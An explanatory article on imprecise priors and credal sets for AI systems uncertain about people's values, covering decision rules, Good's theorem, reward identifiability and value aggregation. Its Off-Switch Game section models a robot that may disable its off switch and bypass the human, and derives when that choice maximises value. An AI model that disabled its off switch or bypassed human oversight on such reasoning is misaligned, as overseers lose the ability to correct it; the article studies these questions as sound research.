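# Imprecise priors over unknown values in AI decision-making

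## Unknown objectives and sets of probabilities

When an AI system acts on someone's behalf, the best option depends on what that person values, and the system often has only partial information about this. The standard approach in Bayesian decision theory is to assign a probability to each candidate account of the person's values and choose the option with the highest expected value. An imprecise prior replaces that single assignment of probabilities with a set of assignments. Each option then has a range of expected values, so the system needs a further rule for choosing.

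Philosophers and statisticians developed most of the theory of such sets for uncertainty about facts, such as the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. The definitions apply almost unchanged to uncertainty about values, and the one real difficulty is with units.

### How an objective can be unknown

When developers train an AI system with a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers meaning better), they know its objective in the sense that they can run the function and look at the numbers. They still don't know whether the function matches what the people concerned wanted.

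An AI system's objective can fail to match the user's for ordinary reasons. People give short instructions, which fit many objectives, and examples can fit more than one objective too. Suppose an assistant has watched an office manager delete a hundred duplicate files. The manager may want to free disk space, or may want each record to be findable in exactly one place, and deleting duplicates serves both aims. The assistant could not learn which one the manager has by watching a thousand more duplicates being deleted. The two aims differ over an old but unique file, but when the assistant first encounters one, it has to decide what to do with the file without knowing which aim is right.

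A *value specification* is a complete candidate account of what the system should pursue, written as a reward function or as a utility function, which scores whole outcomes rather than single steps. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the system does after each possible history. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) writes a policy as a function from past actions and rewards to the next action, or to a probability distribution over next actions if the system may randomise. In a one-off choice there is no history, so a policy is a single option.

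### One distribution or many

Suppose there are *n* value specifications, and let $u_i(a)$ be the value of option $a$ under specification $i$. A *single prior* is a list of probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, none negative, that add up to 1. The expected value of the option is then

$$E_p(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, u_i(a).$$

An agent that has one such prior and picks the option with the highest $E_p$ is a *precise Bayesian*.

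A *credal set* $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of these priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) offers a helpful picture, a committee in which every member has an exact opinion and the agent's state of belief is the committee as a whole. Theorists usually take the set to be closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (if two priors are in it, so is every weighted average of them). The *lower* and *upper expectation* of an option are its smallest and largest expected values over the set:

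$$\underline{E}(a) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} E_p(a), \qquad \overline{E}(a) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} E_p(a).$$

These two numbers can be read as prices. The lower expectation is the most the agent would willingly pay for the option, and the upper expectation is the least it would accept to give the option up. At prices in between, it is not committed to buying or selling. For a precise Bayesian, the two prices are the same.

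The minimum is easy to find, even though a convex set with more than one member has infinitely many, because $E_p(a)$ is linear in the probabilities. A linear function on a closed convex set of this sort reaches its minimum and maximum at *extreme points*, the corners of the set, which are the members that are not weighted averages of two other members. With two value specifications, the credal set is an interval for the probability of the first, so there are two corners to check. With more specifications and finitely many constraints on the set, the calculation is a linear program, as Troffaes (2018) points out in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*.

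### The shared drive

The owner of a shared drive tells an assistant to tidy it. The owner wants to free up space under specification A, and to keep the records under specification B. The assistant can delete the old files, keep and reorganize them all, or compress them into an archive, which frees some space but makes the records slow to access. Let $p$ be the probability of A, and suppose the assistant's evidence only narrows $p$ to between 0.3 and 0.7.

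| Option | Value under A | Value under B | Expected value | Lower | Upper | With the single prior *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | 0 | 10*p* | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Keep | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − *p*) | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Archive | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A precise Bayesian deletes the files with a prior of 0.6 and keeps them with a prior of 0.4, switching at exactly 0.5. No single prior leads it to archive, because the larger of $10p$ and $10(1-p)$ is always at least 5, which exceeds Archive's 4.5. Archive still beats Delete when $p$ is below 0.45 and Keep when $p$ is above 0.55, so an option can beat each alternative under some priors without being the best option under any.

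Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, posed a choice with the same structure. One gamble wins 55 dollars if a hypothesis is true and loses 45 if it is false, a second wins 55 if the hypothesis is false and loses 45 if it is true, and the third option is to decline both. Adding 45 to every payoff and dividing by ten gives the payoffs in the shared drive example. Levi's hypotheses were about the state of the world, with the value of money fixed in advance, and he allowed any probability from 0 to 1.

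The lower and upper values in the table don't show how the options compare under each distribution. Delete and Keep have the same interval, 3 to 7, but their values move in opposite directions as $p$ changes (they always sum to 10), and the difference between them ranges from −4 to 4. An agent that looked only at intervals might wrongly conclude that they are interchangeable. Overlapping intervals can also hide the fact that one option is always better. Suppose the assistant could delete the files and also send the owner a list of what it deleted, and suppose the list is worth an extra 0.5 under either specification. The interval for this option is 3.5 to 7.5, which overlaps heavily with Delete's, but the option is better than Delete alone under every distribution in the set. The agent therefore has to compare the options under each distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns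 for this sort of reason that upper and lower values summarize a credal set but are no substitute for it.

Troffaes models the payoff of a decision as a function of some unknown quantity and assumes that one fixed utility scale applies whatever the quantity turns out to be. Hardly anyone would object when the quantity is the result of a coin toss, but the assumption is more substantial when the quantity is the value specification itself. A standard von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function has no natural zero or unit, so doubling every payoff under B gives an equally good description of an owner who wants records kept. Keep would then be worth 0 under A and 20 under B, and Archive would be worth 4.5 and 9. With the prior of 0.6, Keep would now have the highest expected payoff at 8, compared with 6.3 for Archive and 6 for Delete. The numbers in the table therefore include a judgment that ten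 units of satisfaction under A count for as much as ten under B. This judgment is needed whether the probabilities are given by a credal set or a single precise prior.

Troffaes also assumes that the decision does not influence the unknown quantity. This assumption seems safe enough for the shared drive, but it would fail for an assistant that could persuade the owner to stop caring about records.

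### Sets that look alike

The interval from 0.3 to 0.7 represents a set of distributions over reward functions. It is informative because the assistant has enough evidence to rule out near-certainty in either direction, though not to settle on a single probability.

Some methods drop the probabilities and carry only a list of reward functions that might be right, here A and B. For calculating lower and upper expectations, this list is the same as a credal set that contains every distribution over it, so $p$ may be anything from 0 to 1. The corners of that set are certainty in A and certainty in B. Delete and Keep now each range from 0 to 10, while Archive stays at 4.5. Troffaes describes the two extremes of the general model for uncertainty about facts. Shrinking the set to one distribution gives ordinary expected utility, and enlarging it to all distributions gives complete ignorance, where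 the lower expectation of an option is its worst payoff. An assistant that works from the list alone discards whatever evidence supported 0.3 and 0.7.

One qualification is needed before treating the list and the full set of distributions as equivalent for every purpose. Raise Archive's value from 4.5 to 5.5. Neither A nor B taken alone puts Archive first, since each prefers a 10 to a 5.5. A prior of 0.5 does put it first, at 5.5 against 5 and 5. Anyone who asks which options come out best somewhere in the set will get a different answer depending on whether the set includes the mixtures or only the corners. (Levi's paper has this variant as well, with the gambles changed to win 45 and lose 55.)

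Uncertainty about a person's values is most easily confused with the case where the person has several utilities at once. For example, an owner may want both space and the records without ever having settled how much of one to give up for the other. There is no fact about whether A or B is correct for the assistant to discover, so it cannot meaningfully assign a probability to A being correct. Levi's framework separates the two cases by giving an agent both a credal state, which is a set of permissible probability functions, and a value structure, which is a set of permissible utility functions. His "cross product rule" pairs every member of one set with every member of the other to get the permissible ways of computing expected utility.

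The arithmetic for the divided owner can look identical. If A gets weight $w$ and B gets $1-w$, with $w$ running from 0.3 to 0.7, Delete again ranges from 3 to 7. The two cases differ when the assistant asks the owner what they want. An owner with settled values that the assistant doesn't know can resolve the uncertainty by replying "space, please". A divided owner may have no answer, or may have to work one out, in which case the question has changed the owner's values rather than revealed them. Adding a third specification that weights A and B equally doesn't help, because it describes an owner who has decided on an even trade-off. An assistant could also face both difficulties together, unsure whether its owner is settled on space, settled on records, or torn. A prior over value specifications, whether precise or imprecise, doesn't naturally represent the torn owner, because each specification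 is by definition one complete account of an owner's values.

### Where credal sets came from

The idea that some probabilities have no exact value is at least a century old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* starts with John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be ranked by size. It then covers the statistician I. J. Good, who held that most subjective probabilities can be placed only within an interval of values.

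The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg made the issue vivid for economists. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he asked whether there are uncertainties that are not risks. In one of his examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and someone draws a ball at random. Bet I pays 100 dollars on red, and bet II pays the same on black. Many people prefer bet I. Bet III pays on red or yellow, and bet IV pays on black or yellow. Many of the same people prefer bet IV to bet III.

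No single prior fits both choices. Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be the probabilities of red, black and yellow. Preferring bet I to bet II requires $r > b$, while preferring bet IV to bet III requires $b + y > r + y$, so $b > r$. A credal set can represent what these people seem to be responding to, which is that the chance of red is exactly 1/3 while the chance of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, with yellow making up the rest. Bet I then has an expected value of about 33 dollars, while bet II's can be anywhere from 0 to 67 dollars. Bet IV has an expected value of about 67 dollars, while bet III's can be anywhere from 33 to 100 dollars. In both pairs, people choose the bet whose expected value they know.

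Another version uses two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. EconPort's *Experimental discussion of the Ellsberg paradox* reports that Ellsberg tried his thought experiment on leading economists of the day, including Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu.

How much the urn experiments show is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the pattern as robust among many experimental subjects, but also cites later experiments that found it less common than people had supposed. It also reports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation that someone who offers you a bet on an unknown proportion may well know something you don't, and that suspicion of this could lead a Bayesian with precise probabilities to make the same choices. The urn cases also involve unknown facts rather than unknown values, since everybody involved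 agrees that 100 dollars is better than nothing. They make credal sets intelligible as a state of mind, but they don't show that an AI system should have one about its users' values, which requires a separate argument.

Levi established credal sets in philosophy with *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) and his 1980 book *The Enterprise of Knowledge*. His most useful contribution here may be a distinction between two readings of the same set. On the first, the agent has, or is committed to having, one exact prior, and the set lists the possibilities for what it is. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, calls this imprecision and regards it as fully compatible with orthodox Bayesianism. On the second, which he calls indeterminacy, the agent treats several priors as permissible and there is no further fact about which one is really its own. The urn example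 illustrates the difference, because an agent with a single hidden prior would have to choose consistently with it in both pairs of bets, and so could not prefer both bet I and bet IV.

For software, the distinction is quite concrete. An auditor who cannot read off an assistant's exact prior might write down "between 0.3 and 0.7", and this imprecision is in the auditor's knowledge of the prior. An assistant that computes with the whole interval runs a different calculation from one that uses a single exact prior.

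Levi also insisted on convexity. If an agent is torn between two distributions, he reasoned, then every weighted average of them is a possible resolution of the conflict, and the agent should not exclude it in advance. But averaging two priors can introduce a correlation that neither contains. Suppose two priors both treat whether an owner cares about space and whether the owner cares about privacy as independent questions. The first prior gives each "yes" a probability of 1/3, and the second gives each 2/3. Their even average gives each "yes" a probability of 1/2, but it gives the two together 5/18, where independence would require 1/4. Under the averaged prior, an interest in space is therefore evidence of an interest in privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same numbers for ordinary propositions, and it finds Levi's argument for convexity not especially clear.

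The statistician Peter Walley developed these ideas into a full mathematical theory in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, from which the field largely takes its name. He worked with lower expectations, which he called lower previsions and interpreted as buying prices. Walley (1996) brought the theory into artificial intelligence, comparing it with Bayesian probabilities and two other measures of uncertainty for use in expert systems. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Walley (1999) acknowledged that sets of probability measures may not be informative enough for some purposes. More recently, Kosoy has applied credal sets to machine learning theory, in a model where an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and an adversary picks the distribution of results from a credal set attached to that action. The credal sets in this model represent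 uncertainty about outcomes, and the model takes as given which outcomes are good.

A credal set represents the assistant's uncertainty, but deciding what to do with the drive requires a separate rule. Gamma-maximin picks the option with the highest lower expectation, and minimax regret picks the one whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. Maximality rejects an option only if a single rival does better under every distribution in the set, while E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution. These rules can disagree. Troffaes applied three of them to six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. Maximality kept four bets and E-admissibility kept three, while gamma-maximin chose a bet that E-admissibility had rejected, which pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands.

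## The case for a single prior

An agent with a single prior does not have to choose between gamma-maximin, minimax regret and the other decision rules for credal sets. Defenders of the single prior also argue that it can make an AI system appropriately cautious, because an agent that is unsure what people want has reasons to ask them and not to disable its off switch.

### When the agent cannot learn more

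If the assistant with the shared drive will never learn more about its owner's values, its uncertainty makes no difference to what it does. With a prior of 0.6, the expected values of Delete, Keep and Archive are 6, 4 and 4.5, so it chooses Delete. An assistant certain of a reward function that gives the three actions those same values would also choose Delete.

This also holds for long sequences of actions. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the agent moves from state to state and each state $s$ has a reward $R(s)$, with later rewards counting for less. The value of a policy $\pi$ is a weighted sum of these rewards:

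$$V(\pi, R) = \sum_s w_\pi(s)\, R(s).$$

The weight $w_\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted. It depends on the policy and the environment, but not on the reward function. Averaging over the prior therefore changes only the rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_R[V(\pi, R)] = \sum_s w_\pi(s)\, \mathbb{E}[R(s)] = V(\pi, \bar{R}),$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward function. The policy that does best on average across the reward functions is the best policy for their average.

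In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved this for environments with finitely many states. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) extended the result to infinite state spaces and any distribution over reward functions, provided total rewards are bounded. They also trained a model to predict rewards from people's behaviour by minimizing squared error, and proved that under their assumptions such a model converges on the average reward given that behaviour. A developer who uses this method gets a precise Bayesian's policy without writing down a prior, because the mix of tasks in the training data serves as one. Both results are about unknown rewards, so they don't have to be adapted from results about uncertainty over facts.

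Choi and Kim objected to treating the average as an estimate of what a person wants. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), they showed that the best policy for the average reward can be inconsistent with the person's own behaviour. The variant of the shared drive with Archive at 5.5 shows how this might happen. With a prior of 0.5, an owner with the average reward function would archive the files, but the assistant is certain that its real owner would either delete or keep them. The average describes the real owner badly, but archiving is still the best choice for an assistant that can't find out which owner it has.

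### The Off-Switch Game

The averaging result stops applying once the assistant can learn about the owner's values, because its action then depends on which reward function is correct. An assistant that asks the owner and gets a truthful answer deletes under A and keeps under B, for a value of 10 either way. If it doesn't ask, its highest expected value is 6. Asking therefore raises the expected value by 4, so the assistant should ask unless the interruption lowers the value to the owner by more than that. An assistant that was certain of the average reward function would expect no benefit from asking.

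*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) applies this reasoning to a robot that a person can switch off. The robot aims to maximize the human's utility but does not know the utility $U$ of the act it is considering. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human (by disabling the off switch, for instance), switch itself off, or announce the act and wait for the human to decide whether to stop it. The robot and the human share the following payoffs:

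| Robot's move | Human would stop it | Human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Announce and wait | 0 | $U$ |

Suppose the act is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human who knows the value of the act will allow it when it is worth +4 and stop it when it is worth −4. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4. The gain of 1.6 over acting at once is the expected loss the human prevents.

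More generally, deferral to such a human is worth the expected value of the better of acting and stopping, and this is never less than the value of whichever looks better in advance:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

The two sides are equal if the robot already knows whether the act is good or bad. A robot certain that its act was worth 0.8 would get 0.8 whether it acted at once or waited for a rational human, and would prefer to act at once if there were any chance of the human stopping it by mistake. The robot would also have no reason to wait if it treated the human's decision as a random event, such as lightning hitting the power supply, because it would then learn nothing about the act from being switched off.

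All of this assumes a human who is both rational and informed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch. To study human error, they supposed that the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an act worth $U$, the gain from deferring is

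$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$ and $C$ is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions respond to how good the act is. The second is what overruling would cost if it happened at random.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the normal distribution and calculated the values for any belief and any rate of human error. To apply their approach to the example with stakes of 4, let $p$ be the probability that the act is good and $q$ the probability that the human decides correctly, which I assume is the same for good and bad acts. Deferring is worth $4(p + q - 1)$ and acting at once is worth $4(2p - 1)$, so deferring is better if and only if $q$ is greater than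 $p$. With $p$ at 0.6, deferring to a human who is right 90% of the time is worth 2.0. If the human is right less than 60% of the time, the robot should act without waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a designer who knows how $U$ varies among customers, perhaps from market research, and whose robot gets a noisy signal of its own customer's utility. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior (the probabilities after updating on the signal). Exaggerating its uncertainty made it more willing to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. These results favour an accurate single prior, at least for a designer who knows how $U$ varies among customers.

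### Good's theorem

In the Off-Switch Game, waiting is like running a free experiment to find out whether the act is good. I. J. Good proved a general theorem about such experiments in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

Good's theorem states that a precise Bayesian never lowers its expected value by looking at free evidence before it chooses, and raises it if there is any chance that the evidence will change its choice. Let the possible results be $e_1, e_2, \dots$, and let $u(a)$ be the utility of option $a$. Then

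$$\sum_k P(e_k) \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid e_k] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_k P(e_k)\, \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid e_k].$$

On the left, the agent picks the best option for each result. On the right, it has to pick one option for all of them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income and can either set one tax regime for the whole country or give each state the regime that works best there. Choosing state by state can't produce less total income, since the government could always give every state the same regime.

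Good proved the theorem for uncertainty about the world. The proof carries over to unknown values if the value specifications play the part of states of the world and share a common utility scale. It also needs some conditions, several of which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out:

- The evidence must cost nothing, including time and missed opportunities.
- Looking must not affect the thing in question. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and checks that it is dry by lighting it. A question about records could similarly cause an owner to start caring about them.
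- The agent must calculate expected utility in the standard way, with probabilities for the states that don't depend on which act it chooses. The theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where an agent can count its own act as evidence about the state.
- The agent must be certain that it will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option, a condition that Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, criticizes.

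Ahmed and Salow found a further problem when observation is inexact. If you glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these three numbers are even, so you become about 67% confident that the number is even, although it is odd. You likewise become about 67% confident that the number is odd whenever it is even. Anyone who bets on odd or even after glancing will therefore pick the losing side every time, and would do better not to look.

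Skyrms's more general version of the theorem helps to explain what goes wrong. It allows evidence as vague as an impression from the owner's tone of voice, as long as the agent trusts the probabilities it will have afterwards. This means that the agent's current probability for a claim, on the supposition that its later probability will be 0.8, is also 0.8. The current probability is then the average of the possible later ones. In the shared drive, the value of the better of Delete and Keep is $\max(10p, 10 - 10p)$, which is V-shaped in $p$. Spreading $p$ out around its current value can only raise the average height on a V-shaped curve, so the agent expects to gain from learning. The clock case violates the trust condition, because anyone who supposes that the glance will leave them 67% confident in "even" should now be certain that the number is odd.

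### Coherence and simplicity

Suppose the assistant is allowed to toss a fair coin to choose between Delete and Keep. The toss has an expected value of 5 under both specification A and specification B. Archive gives only 4.5 under both, so the toss is better whatever the owner values. On this view, no one should choose Archive, which Section 1 gave as an example of an option that is not optimal under any single prior.

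The complete class theorem generalizes the point. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every specification and better under at least one. When there are finitely many specifications and the agent can randomize, every undominated policy maximizes expected value under some prior. With two specifications, each policy is a point on a graph, with its value under A on one axis and its value under B on the other. Randomizing between policies fills in the lines between their points, so the available policies form a convex region. An undominated policy lies on the upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the relative weights of A and B, and scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives a prior under which the policy maximizes expected value.

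An agent that leaves options incomparable can also lose value over a series of choices. Take section 1's option of deleting with a list, which is always worth 0.5 more than plain deletion. With $p$ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, Keep is incomparable with both forms of deletion. Maximality therefore lets the assistant switch its plan from deleting with a list to keeping, and then from keeping to plain deletion. Each switch is permissible on its own, but together they lose 0.5 under every prior. A precise Bayesian avoids this loss because it switches only when the new plan has at least as much expected value as the old one.

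The complete class theorem shows that some prior fits each undominated policy, but it doesn't determine which prior the assistant should have. An agent that reasons with a credal set could also satisfy the theorem if its policy happens to be best under one of the priors. For instance, the coin toss is among the best options when $p$ is 0.5, and gamma-maximin would choose it too.

Critics of imprecise probability doubt that a credal set contributes anything if the rule for using it always produces behaviour that fits some single prior. If the rule sometimes produces behaviour that fits no single prior, they argue, it sometimes recommends a dominated policy. They add that strong theoretical arguments support maximizing expected value, while no comparable argument singles out one of the rules for credal sets.

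Defenders of a single prior also complain that credal sets give little guidance. In the shared drive example, maximality permits deleting, keeping and archiving when $p$ runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and there is no coin. It settles the choice between Delete and Keep only if the interval lies entirely on one side of 0.5. Gamma-maximin does give an answer, but critics say that with a realistically wide set every option looks terrible and the agent chooses the least catastrophic one. Others object that credal sets express some doubts as probabilities and others as membership of the set, for no principled reason. The interval from 0.3 to 0.7 also requires two exact numbers instead of one.

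Another objection is that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise probabilities under the plausible decision theories available, so an agent with a credal set may prefer to avoid free evidence. Bradley and Steele (2015), who show this in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, describe it as a conflict between two compelling positions: that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, and that rational agents may have imprecise beliefs. According to Ahmed and Salow, Good raised the worry in 1974 and credited it to Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld.

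A more practical argument is that a single prior is simpler to use. It gives one expected value for each option, while a set of priors requires finding the minimum and maximum of that value over the set, which is harder for an agent that already struggles to calculate one value. Even Good, who regarded exact probabilities as less fundamental than inexact ones, used exact values when discussing weights of evidence "for the sake of simplicity", because he thought generalizing would make the discussion less clear.

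### A prior over priors

A single probability doesn't seem to show how well founded it is, since 0.6 could come from a survey of ten thousand owners or from a guess. Precise Bayesians can answer that doubt about the prior is just more uncertainty, which they can represent with a second-level prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of $p$.

For a one-off choice, only the average value of $p$ matters, because expected value is linear in $p$. The rest of the distribution over $p$ matters when the assistant learns. Suppose that one assistant is certain that 60% of owners want space, while another thinks it equally likely that 30% do or that 90% do. Both assign a probability of 0.6 to their own owner wanting space, and both would delete the files. Each then learns that another owner, drawn at random, wants records kept. The first assistant stays at 0.6. For the second, this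 observation had a probability of 0.7 if 30% of owners want space and 0.1 if 90% do, so it now assigns a probability of 7/8 to the 30% figure. Its probability that its own owner wants space falls to 0.375, and it keeps the files.

This seems a good answer to the objection that a precise Bayesian can't distinguish a firm probability from a shaky one. It is less convincing to someone who doesn't know which prior to use, because the second-level prior also needs exact numbers. The example gave no reason why 30% and 90% should be equally likely, and a third level would raise the same question.

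### A number that evidence doesn't fix

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution over rewards for a modeller who is completely agnostic, and other distributions for problems in which most states have little reward or a few states are goals. These are sensible choices, and with enough informative evidence the prior often matters little. But behaviour may not provide that evidence. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that many combinations of a reward function and a way of acting on it can explain the same behaviour, so behaviour does not identify the reward without further assumptions.

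For example, suppose the office manager from section 1 is equally likely to delete duplicates under either possible aim. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these likelihoods, which is 1, so watching the deletions doesn't change the odds. An assistant that starts with a probability of 0.51 for saving space will still have 0.51 after a thousand deletions, and one that starts with 0.49 will still have 0.49. On the shared drive, the first assistant would delete the files and the second would keep them.

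The decision to defer can be just as sensitive to the prior. In the Off-Switch Game with stakes of 4, suppose the human decides correctly 65% of the time. A robot with a prior of 0.6 that its act is good will wait for the human, since waiting is worth 1.0 and acting 0.8. With a prior of 0.7, waiting is worth 1.4 and acting 1.6, so the robot bypasses the human. If the available evidence fits both priors equally well, the choice between them determines whether the robot defers.

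## Reasons for a set of priors, and how to build one

The office manager's deletions fit two aims equally well, so what happens to the old files depends on the assistant's prior. Research on learning rewards from people suggests that this problem is too common for developers to ignore. Values also bring two difficulties that urns don't, because people disagree about values and the candidate specifications have no common unit.

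### What behaviour leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even with unlimited data, a learner cannot tell some pairs of reward functions apart.

Such pairs are easy to construct by choosing any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$ and adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. Over a long sequence of moves, each step takes away what the step before it added, so only the starting state's $-\Phi(s)$ remains. Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Researchers call this change potential shaping. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that potential shaping is essentially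 the only ambiguity, provided the observer knows how the environment works and how heavily the person discounts the future. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to infinite sets of states and actions, where behaviour also does not determine the rewards of situations the person never reaches.

An observer often has to infer a person's preferences, beliefs about the environment and discount factor together. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the unknowns in this problem. With 10 states and 3 actions, its formulas give 321 unknown numbers, while a complete description of the person's behaviour supplies only 20. Economists usually close much of the gap by assuming that people's beliefs about the environment are correct.

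Asking people which of two outcomes they prefer also leaves gaps, because comparisons reveal the order of the outcomes but not the scale of the reward, as *UBP2* (2026) points out. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, in a model where each response's value has a mean and a spread, multiplying all the means and spreads by the same number leaves the probability of every comparison unchanged. Such ambiguity can affect what an assistant should do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a task that can end early. Adding 1 to the reward for every step doesn't change anyone's preference between two clips of equal length, but it can make prolonging the task more rewarding than finishing it.

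Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the assistant acts in the environment where it learned. Skalse and colleagues showed that most kinds of data determine the best policy there, even when they don't determine the reward. The ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. Suppose that filing a document puts it on a fast disk half the time and on a slow disk otherwise. A reward of 5 for either disk gives filing an average of 5, and so does a reward of 10 for the fast disk and 0 for the slow one, so both explain the same behaviour. In an office with only slow disks, filing is worth 5 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that when rewards can depend on where an action leads, many kinds of data put no limit on the expected reward of an action whose results differ in the new environment.

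All of these results assume some known relation between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption and let the observer be unsure how people plan as well as what they want. Any reward function then fits any behaviour. The office manager might want a cluttered drive and consistently fail to get one. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule this out, because reversing both the reward and the way of planning gives an explanation about as simple as the original. (Their argument for this is partly informal, since simplicity depends on the programming language.) They concluded that the observer needs assumptions about people that no observation can supply. A credal set needs such assumptions too, because if it included one prior that put nearly all its probability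 on a reward function and another that put nearly all on its negative, it would give almost no guidance about what to do.

### People who disagree

The usual model of preference data assumes that everyone who supplies it has the same underlying preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the data are often mixed and that a common fix is to give each person a separate reliability parameter. This helps if some people are careless, but not much if careful people want different things.

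If an assistant will serve one owner drawn at random from a population, the share of owners who want space is a reasonable probability that this one does. But suppose ten people share the drive, and six want space while four want the records. The assistant then knows what everyone wants, and 0.6 is a proposal about how much weight the six should get. It counts each person equally, but the four may have more at stake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly describes the reward that developers learn from human feedback as "partially identified, aggregation-dependent". Using a set of weights can leave open how to combine people's preferences, but the set then represents an unresolved conflict, like the divided owner's, rather than ignorance of a fact.

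The principles that people share can also conflict. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley started from a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about ranking populations. It uses four conditions that are hard to reject. One is that some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely good. Another is that a population doesn't get worse if people with good lives join it and everyone already there becomes better off. Together, the four conditions produce a cycle in which each population must be at least as good as the one before it and at least one must be strictly better, so no utility function can satisfy all four. Eckersley argued that learning from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because people's pairwise choices contain the same tensions.

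He proposed making the objective uncertain, and proved how much uncertainty this takes. If the system can leave some pairs of populations unranked, it must leave at least two steps of the cycle unranked, because if only one were, the other steps would determine its ranking. If the system instead has a probability distribution over complete rankings, the probabilities of breaking each step add up to at least 1, because every complete ranking breaks at least one step. In a cycle of four steps, at least one condition must therefore have at least a 25% chance of being wrong.

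This is an argument against certainty, and a precise Bayesian can accept it, since a single distribution over rankings can meet the bound. The theorem doesn't determine how to divide the doubt among the four conditions. Each could have a 25% chance of being wrong, or one could have a 70% chance and the others 10% each. Someone with no reason to prefer either distribution might want to keep both, which requires a credal set.

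### No common unit

Competing objectives can be combined by setting an exchange rate between them, but Eckersley objected that a fixed rate between total and average wellbeing makes little conceptual sense. A rate that seems sensible for today's population could make the average almost irrelevant if technology allowed a much larger population. The expected values for the shared drive also depend on an exchange rate, since they count one unit under A as equal to one unit under B.

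Suppose someone multiplies every payoff under specification $i$ by a positive factor $c_i$. The expected value of an option $a$ becomes

$$\sum_i p_i c_i\, u_i(a) = C \sum_i q_i\, u_i(a), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i c_i}{C}, \qquad C = \sum_j p_j c_j.$$

$C$ is the same for every option, so it can't affect which option is best. Changing the units therefore has the same effect on choice as keeping them and replacing each probability $p_i$ with $q_i$, which is proportional to $p_i c_i$.

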